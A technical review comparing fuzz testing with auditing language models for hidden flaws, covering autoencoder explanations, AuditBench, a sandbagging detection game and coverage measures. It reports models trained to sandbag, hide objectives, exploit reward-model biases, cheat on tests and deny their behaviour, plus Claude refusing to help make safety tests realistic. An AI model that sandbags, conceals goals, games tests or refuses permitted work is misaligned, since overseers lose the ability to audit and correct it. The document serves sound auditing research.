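The easiest check is to compare an explanation with the prompt. In the rhyming experiment with the man who grabs a carrot, an explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt.

Mistakes like this are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were accurate 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named things and 24% for claims about details. Lek and colleagues tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for smaller open models and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims.

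The explanations in that study were still informative. A language model that read only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source text gave a performer's real name, and the explanation indicated that someone's real name was coming up but gave several invented names.

Dingeto tested how much these details matter to the reconstructor by changing one specific claim at a time in explanations for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the reconstructor seems to depend mostly on the gist of an explanation.

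*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports a more extreme experiment on the same small model, in which Claude wrote false statements for the first stage of training and reinforcement then ran as usual. The resulting autoencoder scored 68%, against 70% for one trained normally. Only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one, which is also poor. Even the false examples usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may account for much of the score. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can score highly with almost entirely false explanations, but the percentages may not apply to larger models.

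Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which they found are more likely to be true. This is sensible advice for finding leads, but the danger may depend on a detail that a theme doesn't capture, such as whether the model is planning to deceive someone or has noticed that someone else is.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this kind of distinction. A language model acting as a monitor had to rank a true account of a conversation above false ones that differed in one or two claims. A score of 0% means the monitor did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% is perfect. The monitor scored 12% and about 25% when it read explanations from two autoencoders, and at least 92% when it read the conversation itself.

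#### Training for accuracy

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. For the last 50 rounds of training, they had a language model check the explanations against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used this check throughout training, the explanations became vague.

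But an auditor most wants to verify claims about the model's reasoning, which the judge can't check against the text. Training on checkable claims might make claims about reasoning more accurate too, or it might only teach the verbaliser to be careful about what it says about the prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing also built a test where they could check whether a misleading hint had influenced the model's answer. The hint was a square beside a wrong option, as in one of the noise experiments. When Qwen3-8B got the question wrong, they removed the hint and ran the model again. If the answer changed, the hint had influenced it. A judge then tried to tell from the explanations whether it had. The judge's accuracy improved early in training, but further training and the changes to the method added little.

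They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a similar test on two other models, in which a simple probe found this information in the activations, while the explanations never mentioned the hint. At least in those models, the verbaliser seems to have lost the information when it put the activations into words.

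### Changing the state and watching the behaviour

A stronger test is to alter the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" was such a test, but it worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, and this had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The plan may be spread over several tokens, or matter more at a different layer.

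The rhyme experiment may not show that the original state was a plan. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering vector may simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The explanations did mention it, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random steering vector. Since the edit didn't name an odd number, it can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer.

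Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that influenced Claude's choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues for a weaker reading, in which the state affects the choice but could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. Using the same steering vector on a different question, such as which of two numbers would earn more, could help narrow this down. A belief about the reward should affect that answer too, but a tendency to pick even numbers might not.

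The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and the calculation, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface. In fuzzing, a crash that nobody else could reproduce would be a weak bug report.

### Varying the prompt

A searcher can also change the prompt and see whether the suspicious sign appears when it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied heavily on this approach to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any explanation showed this suspicion. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic reports that 26% of responses counted as aware on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming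 problems.

Looking at 50 explanations makes false alarms more likely. If one explanation in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and these errors were independent, about 5% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). In ordinary coding sessions, the automatic grader flagged 2 of 50 responses, both from conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers then tried to raise and lower Claude's awareness of being tested. When they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences could have been chance. Steering Claude towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction.

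These results show that the measure tracks something related to testing. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't check it against the model's actual belief, because nobody can observe that belief directly. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, a state representing that a prompt sounds artificial would respond to the same changes. A model could detect that a question looks like an exam without inferring that someone is evaluating the model.

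The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, Claude's responses mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the explanations did. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even explanations right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

### Looking for the cause in the training data

The investigation into Claude's unexpected Russian replies went further because the explanations pointed to something the researchers could look for. In one case, Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt, a possible cause, to "champagne". The explanations had also referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared.

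They then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In each one, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language Claude was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so a general tendency to invent foreign languages was unlikely to account for the mentions. The researchers guessed what kind of faulty training data could cause the switches, and later found the half-translated examples.

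This is much better evidence than the explanations alone, because the faulty data exists whether or not the verbaliser was right. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report retraining the model without the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Large training sets contain many strange examples, so finding one that fits a suspicion doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour. Here the match was specific enough that the faulty data very likely did.

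### Using a second method

In another case, Claude used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before Claude used the calculator and influenced the answer more than the calculator's result did.

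Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A monitor that flagged any mention of deception would have flagged this case.

#### Activation oracles

Activation oracles could also serve as the second method. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction told the model to do or whether a text is positive, and on predicting the text before or after an activation. A searcher can then ask an oracle directly about a suspicion that came from an autoencoder.

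The disadvantage of questioning an oracle is that the question itself suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could make a plausible guess. Anthropic also warns that an oracle may draw conclusions that the model hasn't. If a model has noticed several facts about a user without putting them together, the oracle might infer from them that the user is Irish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. A sensible control would be to ask the same question about unrelated prompts, and to ask about other nationalities.

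Two methods that read the same activations may agree because they make the same mistake. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes Claude refusing to help make safety tests more realistic, saying this would undermine them. The researchers wondered whether this was a false excuse. Features related to harmful and deceptive requests were active while Claude read the prompt, and an activation oracle also described a harmful request. This supports the view that Claude sincerely misjudged the task. But the prompt was about preventing a model from recognising a test, so both methods could have been responding to its subject matter.

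### A ladder of evidence

These checks can be arranged roughly from weakest to strongest, though an investigation may skip some of them.

| Evidence | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One description sounds alarming | A mention of deception at a single token | The verbaliser may have invented it |
| 2. The same theme recurs | Repeated references to Russian | The theme may come from the prompt |
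| 3. A second method agrees | The rigged calculator | Both methods may misread the activations |
| 4. Changing the prompt changes the sign as predicted | More realistic safety tests | The change may have affected something else |
| 5. Changing the state changes behaviour as predicted | "Reward" edited to "penalty" | The state may matter for a different reason |
| 6. A likely cause turns up | Half-translated training data | The data may not be responsible |
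| 7. Removing the cause removes the behaviour | None of these case studies | There may be other causes |

None of the first four checks is equivalent to rerunning a crash, because the description of the state could still be wrong in each case. Changing the state comes closer. If a model misbehaves on a real prompt and reliably stops when a researcher alters one state, but not when the researcher makes random changes of the same size, that is good evidence that the state contributes to the behaviour. This evidence is about as convincing as a rerun crash, but it doesn't establish that the state is an intention to deceive.

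Finding a likely cause is like tracing a crash to a suspicious line of code. Removing the cause is like fixing that line and rerunning the saved input, and only this step tests the whole explanation. The researcher should also retrain a comparison model with the suspect data left in, because retraining alone might change the behaviour.

For the Russian replies, a researcher could do this and count how many were still in the wrong language. Unspoken awareness of being tested is harder to check, because the explanations may be the only sign of it. If the explanations stopped mentioning tests after retraining, the researcher would still not know whether the awareness had gone.

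## Testing the search on models with planted flaws

When a search finds nothing, either there is nothing to find or the search missed it. Fuzzer developers therefore test their tools on programs with known bugs. AI researchers similarly test their searches on models they have trained to have a hidden flaw. These are often called model organisms.

### How researchers compare fuzzers

Fuzzing is random, so the same fuzzer can do well on one run and badly on the next. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared the fuzzer AFL with a modified version called AFLFast. On one program, a single run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, and a single run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, however, AFLFast had the higher median, about 1,250 compared with 400 for AFL.

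The time limit also affects the comparison. On another program, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours, while AFLFast had found nearly 40. After 24 hours, AFL had found 39 and AFLFast 52. Klees and colleagues recommend repeated runs of at least 24 hours, several sets of starting files, and a statistical test of the difference. They found flaws in the methods of all 32 earlier papers they examined.

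"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" also advises against counting crashes. In one program, AFL's method of removing duplicates left 57,142 supposedly different crashing inputs, but nine patches fixed all the crashes. It is better to count known bugs, which researchers can plant in a program or take from its history.

The LAVA tool automatically inserts artificial bugs into programs. It runs a program on a sample file and looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that corrupts memory if those bytes equal a particular four-byte number, which random guessing would almost never find.

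Magma's developers took already-fixed security bugs from widely used open-source software and put them back into newer versions. They also added a check beside each bug that records whether a run reached the faulty code and whether it met the conditions for the fault. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 24-hour tests of Magma's latest version, three fuzzers together reached 77 of 127 bugs and triggered 43. AFL++ triggered 40, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10.

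### Inserted bugs can be too easy

The usual complaint about inserted bugs is that they may differ from the ones programmers make by accident. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found most of the inserted bugs but none of the 50 natural bugs already reported in those programs.

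Part of the explanation may be that LAVA places bugs along the route that a sample file takes through the program, so fuzzers don't have to explore far to reach them. The researchers also ran the programs without memory sanitizers, which aren't needed to detect the inserted bugs, so a fuzzer may have triggered some natural bugs without causing a crash.

Fuzzers can also find some inserted bugs through shortcuts. The four-byte number that triggers a LAVA bug appears in the compiled program, so a tester can extract these numbers and give them to the fuzzer as a list of values to try. In one set of tests, AFL found 15 of 861 inserted bugs without this list and 655 with it. A newer kind of inserted bug requires three values from the file to satisfy an equation such as *xy − z = C*. Some fuzzers set *x* and *y* to zero, which left only *z* to find.

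Bundt and colleagues could see how unrealistic the inserted bugs were by comparing them with natural ones. Researchers who plant flaws in language models have no similar collection of natural, concealed flaws, so they have to judge the realism of their tests more indirectly.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 models with planted flaws. Each is a copy of Llama-3.3-70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

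The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two methods of preventing disclosure gives 56 models.

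The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an automatic judge counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

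| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat and generated prompts with the start of the model's reply filled in | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of 50 prepared test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

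Each of the three best tools uses a second language model to write up to 100 varied inputs at a time, runs the target model on all of them and gives the results to the agent. When the agent had to write these inputs itself, its success rate was between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than with chat alone. Generating many inputs automatically seems to account for most of the tools' advantage. In this respect, the most successful tools resemble an ordinary fuzzer more than a search of the model's internals.

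The comparison is less equal than one between fuzzers with the same time limit. The 25,000-token budget covered what the agent wrote but not what the tools returned, so an agent with an input generator could see far more of the model's behaviour than an agent without one.

#### When internal tools helped

The researchers also tested five tools that use the model's internals. These were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. Their usefulness depended on how the target had learned its behaviour:

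- **Documents, milder training against confession.** The average success rate was 46.9% with internal tools and 40.2% with chat alone.
- **Demonstrations, milder training.** Internal tools made almost no difference.
- **Stronger training against confession.** Internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on the models trained on documents and by 3.8 on those trained on demonstrations.

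One model that learned from documents is sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with each of two of the input generators. The sparse autoencoder showed features about AI governance and criticism of governments. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so these results may slightly overstate how well the tools work.

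No internal tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

The test may have put the internal tools at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens returned results only for a fixed set of 50 general prompts, and an internal sign of favouring Anthropic's researchers might not appear on any of them. The input generators accepted hints, so the agent could use them to follow up a suspicion. A fairer test would let an input generator supply prompts to the internal tools.

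#### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues checked separately whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check didn't always help the agent, and the researchers suggest three reasons.

The agent may not use its tools well. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue text without chat formatting, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

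A tool can also distract the agent. The summaries of test conversations came from Petri, an automated auditing tool whose standard scenarios are largely about high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri helped them find a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but they less often found a model that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). Steering towards honesty was even worse, because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have.

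Finally, the agent has to think of the right explanation. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only works for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a very good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for cheating. Someone who already knows the answer sees at once that the feature is relevant, so a researcher who judges a tool by reading its output may overestimate how much it would help. Fuzzer developers have less of this problem because a crash is useful even before anyone understands it.

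#### What the benchmark leaves out

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent has this information. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. A run succeeds if at least one of ten guesses is correct, so a successful run may include nine wrong guesses.

The scoring can also be too harsh. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), which describes a platform for testing fuzzers, warns that a program with inserted bugs may contain other, unknown bugs. Likewise, Llama-3.3-70B had faults before anyone planted new ones, and an agent that reported one of the original faults would get no credit.

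### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute's audit did include harmless models. Taylor and colleagues gave a team of three or four investigators two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. The investigators didn't know which were which, but they had another small model that they knew to be harmless, for comparison.

In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. After each phase, they estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every harmless one at most 50%.

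| Model | Truth | Estimate after phase one | Estimate after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

They got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model harmless would have got three right. The scoring rule probably encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence, but it doesn't explain why Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model they thought safe to deploy after the first phase.

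They relied mainly on transcripts and prompts in that phase. Cedar's mistakes looked ordinary. Yew was functionally a copy of their harmless comparison model, but it seemed suspicious because it repeated commands that had already failed. They expected Yew to be more capable than the comparison model, so they read its ordinary incompetence as a sign of sandbagging.

The second phase went better because the investigators could train each model on one correct solution to a test question. Cedar improved a great deal on several tests. But Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 percentage points on a science test, and the comparison model gained 10 on a different test. The investigators ran out of time before trying this on hacking tasks, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

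#### What the internal tools showed

The deception probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. They gave Cedar clearly higher scores than the comparison model on many of the tests. When the researchers later unlocked Cedar's full abilities with its password, its scores dropped, which suggests the probes were responding to something about the sandbagging.

The investigators saw the high scores at the time but didn't trust them enough to change their verdict. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and repeated answer options, and the investigators had no clean way to subtract this effect. Maple's scores looked high against a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared in a later comparison with a larger set. The investigators sensibly ignored the probe on Oak because it failed a basic check. Its scores didn't rise when they told the model to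 underperform.

After the game, researchers who knew the answers tried noise injection and sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models. Noise injection separated sandbagging from normal performance only weakly. With the autoencoders, they found active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. In Cedar, a feature for admitting that information might be wrong was more active on the tests than in ordinary chat. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original, harmless Llama model was about refusing an unethical request, which an investigator could easily have mistaken for evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether the autoencoders would have helped.

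The result also depended heavily on which models the investigators received. In an earlier trial with five simpler models, investigators caught one of two sandbagging models in a 40-hour investigation, moderately suspected the other and accused none of the harmless ones.

### The hidden-objective audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an earlier, more successful audit. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a concealed goal, and three found the goal.

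Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents a version of this task, using a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was trained on documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models (the models that score answers during training). These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in how reward models give scores, so finding an individual bias, such as the one for chocolate, wasn't enough.

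Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model's internals. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's explanations of the model's activations described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

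This is a real advantage over the other tools, but the test setup made the flaw somewhat easier to find. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder at a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea that connects them. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. It probably also helped that the planted motive had a name and a fictional literature.

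At least one of ten independent runs would succeed between 72% and 80% of the time. Without a crash to identify the successful run, though, someone would have to work out which of ten mostly wrong reports to believe.

### Narrow training leaves traces

The inserted bugs that AFL found from a list of numbers have a close parallel in language models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and calculated the average difference in activations,

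*δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after training − hⱼ before training)*,

at each of the first five tokens *j*. They then turned this difference into a list of likely words and also used it as a steering vector.

The results often showed what the model had learned. One model had learned to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers. The words from its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the texts had nothing to do with cats. An agent given this kind of information identified the general subject of training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

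Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted. If every training example is about baking, a model can do well by always having a slight bias toward baking. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along *δ* with its original value. The models then did worse on their training documents, and two of the three they tested did better on ordinary text.

Broad training like that used to turn a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no trace, so a flaw that arises naturally during such training may be much harder to see. Mixing the planted data with an equal amount of ordinary text also removed most of the trace, but in one model it weakened the planted beliefs too.

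The tools in AuditBench didn't compare the target's activations with the original model's, so they weren't necessarily just detecting the trace. But internal tools helped most on models trained on thousands of documents about a single behaviour, where a strong trace is most likely. They hardly helped on the models trained on demonstrations, which were also trained on an equal number of ordinary conversations.

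The best input generator, which had the model continue a text, may have benefited from the same weakness. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, perhaps because those models reproduced parts of the documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the other two groups.

### Training a model not to confess

Conversely, some planted flaws may be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers trained the model to deny them. A model that picks up a bad habit by accident may not have had this training, so someone might discover the habit just by asking.

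In AuditBench, the success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training against confession. In this second group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

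Sheshadri and colleagues consider training against confession necessary because a model that confesses freely is a poor stand-in for one that conceals its aims. Such training is therefore useful for testing whether a tool works on models that conceal their aims. It is less helpful for estimating how often the tool would find natural flaws, many of which may involve no concealment.

Taylor and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their sandbagging models, which learned directly from training when to underperform. A model that sandbags without being trained to might have to reason about when to do it, and an investigator could catch it by reading that reasoning. But such a model might also resist attempts to bring out its abilities, whereas one correct example was enough to bring out those of the models in the game.

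Traces of narrow training make a test too easy, and training against confession may make it too hard. Nobody knows the size of either effect for natural flaws, so we can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

### What a good score supports

A good score shows that a tool can find certain flaws, planted in certain ways, under the rules of the test. Comparing scores can also support the claim that one tool is better than another, provided the ranking holds across several kinds of training, but the ranking of the internal tools in AuditBench did not.

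The score is a much weaker guide to what a clean result means for a real model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and uses a tool that finds 58% of such flaws and never flags a harmless model. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.042/(0.042 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. If the tool finds only 22% of natural flaws, the chance falls to about 8%. The auditor can't determine from a benchmark of planted flaws which of these figures is right.

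Developers could improve on this by building a benchmark more like Magma. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian would be a good candidate, because its fault arose by accident and researchers have found a likely cause. A collection of such versions would let auditors test their tools on accidental flaws. But it would contain only flaws that somebody had noticed, and Bundt and colleagues warn that testing fuzzers on known bugs can favour the methods that found them.

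## Measuring how much has been searched and deciding when to stop

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was thorough, and someone fuzzing a program can partly measure how thorough it was. A program has a finite number of branches, so a fuzzer's coverage record can help the tester decide when to stop as well as guide the search. A language model has activations instead of branches, and researchers have no agreed way to divide them into parts that a searcher could mark as searched.

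Without such a measure, it is easy to overstate how thorough a search was. Addison points out in *Demystifying Fuzzer Behaviour* that we cannot judge how effectively a company fuzzes its code just from knowing that it does.

### Counting branches

The invented file-reading program has five possible transitions: A to B, A to C, A to D, C to E and D to E. The seed file exercises two of them, so coverage is 40%. The file that starts with N adds a third, and the text record adds the last two.

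*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why it helps to count which parts of a program the tests have run. Inputs that run the same part tend to fail or pass together, so a tester can save effort by trying only a few for each part. Testing every part also covers the unusual cases where rare errors occur. Li and colleagues add that neural networks have no obvious parts that group inputs in this way.

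A tester can't decide when to stop fuzzing a large program from the percentage of code reached alone, because fuzzers rarely reach all the code and some of it may be unreachable. How often new behaviour is still turning up can be a more useful guide.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised an estimate during their wartime codebreaking, and ecologists use it to judge how many species they have yet to see. Marcel Böhme, who studies software testing, has applied it to fuzzing.

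Suppose that each run of a program shows one kind of behaviour, such as a particular path through the code. After *n* runs, let *f₁* be the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

*P(the next run shows a new kind) ≈ f₁/n*.

This is because any one of the *n* runs, had it come last, would have shown something new only if no other run had shown the same kind. In *f₁* of the runs, the kind shown appears exactly once in the record, so a share *f₁/n* of the runs would have been discoveries had they come last.

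The algebra gives the same answer. If kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected value of *f₁/n* is

*Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹*,

and the expected chance that the next run shows a new kind is

*Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ*.

Corresponding terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of *1 − pᵢ*, which is almost 1 for rare kinds. Common kinds contribute almost nothing to either sum.

If a fuzzer has made 1,000,000 runs and seen 50 kinds exactly once, the estimated rate of discovery is 50/1,000,000, or one new kind per 20,000 runs. At 1,000 runs a second, that is one every 20 seconds, so it's worth continuing. If only one kind has appeared exactly once after 100 million runs, the expected wait for the next new kind at the same speed is about 28 hours, and the tester might reasonably stop.

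(If the tester counts transitions instead of whole paths, one run can show several kinds. In that case *f₁/n* estimates the average number of new kinds per run.)

The estimate *f₁/n* is sound only if the runs are independent and the probabilities stay the same, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes the probabilities as it saves new inputs. It needs two lucky changes at once to crash the file-reading program before it saves the text record, and only one afterwards. Most of the past runs come from the earlier period, when a crash was less likely, so *f₁/n* will be too low. A tester who relied on it might stop just after the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program.

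The estimate also applies only to the inputs that this fuzzer generates, so it doesn't cover files that an attacker builds by hand, which come from a different distribution.

For a language model, the bigger difficulty is deciding when two runs show the same kind of behaviour. If every distinct list of activations counts as a separate kind, almost every prompt shows a new one, so *f₁* is close to *n* and the estimate stays near 100% however long the search lasts. If all fluent answers count as one kind, *f₁* is zero after two prompts and the search appears complete. An auditor could get almost any figure in between by grouping the activations more or less finely.

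### Neuron coverage

Ordinary code coverage is little help with a neural network. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a network is mostly a series of matrix multiplications, and its software runs much the same lines of code whatever the input. The interesting differences between runs are in the values the network computes.

In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is covered if its activation exceeds a threshold, often zero, on at least one test input, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are covered.

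Full neuron coverage turned out to be too easy to reach to serve as a stopping rule. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 randomly chosen images gave close to 100% neuron coverage on a network that recognises handwritten digits. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) found that two images were enough for an even smaller network, LeNet-1, and that many more failures turned up after coverage had reached 100%, so a tester who stopped there would have missed them.

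One remedy is to use a finer measure than neuron coverage. Researchers have divided each neuron's range of values into many sections and counted how many the tests reached, or looked for values outside the range seen in training. Sekhon counted combinations of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next. On three small digit classifiers, ten random images gave an average of 30.5% neuron coverage but only 8.9% coverage of these combinations. With 550 images chosen to raise coverage, the figures were 98.5% and 31%.

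Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *NPC* that coarse coverage units miss some of a network's decision logic, while very fine ones require a huge number of inputs, many of which exercise nearly the same logic. The tester has to choose the size of these units, whereas the size of a program's branches follows from how the programmer wrote the code.

Odena and Goodfellow's fuzzer, TensorFuzz, measures coverage by the distance between activations instead of using neurons as units. It stores the activations from earlier inputs and keeps a new input if its activations are further than a chosen distance *L* from all of them. In one test, they trained a digit classifier with deliberately careless arithmetic. None of the images in the standard dataset caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. This was a success for coverage-guided fuzzing of a network, but the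 test had an oracle as clear as a crash, because software can check whether a result is not a number.

A distance can guide a search, but it can't show what percentage has been searched, because the tester doesn't know the total number of regions. That total also depends heavily on *L*. If activations fill a ten-dimensional space, halving *L* multiplies the number of regions by roughly 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

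#### Does more coverage mean more faults found?

Even if a measure makes full coverage hard to reach, it might have little to do with faults. Adversarial inputs are inputs altered to make a network give the wrong answer. Early studies often reported that coverage rose when researchers added them to a test set, but adding them also made the test set larger.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, show how misleading coverage can be. They used a measure that divides each neuron's range into sections. Coverage was 58.53% with their first 5,000 images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%.

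A comparison of equal-sized test sets on nine combinations of network and dataset found that sets with higher neuron coverage generally did not reveal more errors. Measures of how far a network's activations differ from those on its training data did better. In more than half of the nine cases, the best of these measures correlated at least moderately with finding errors. Unusual activations may therefore be worth following up.

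### Neuron coverage on language models

Most of this work was on image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The largest had 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The tasks included classifying news stories, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, translating and summarising. The researchers treated each output of the models' attention and feed-forward modules as a neuron and averaged its value over all the tokens in a text.

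The experiment started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. The table gives their neuron coverage at three thresholds, averaged over the classification tasks.

| Threshold | Llama-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| 0.50 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
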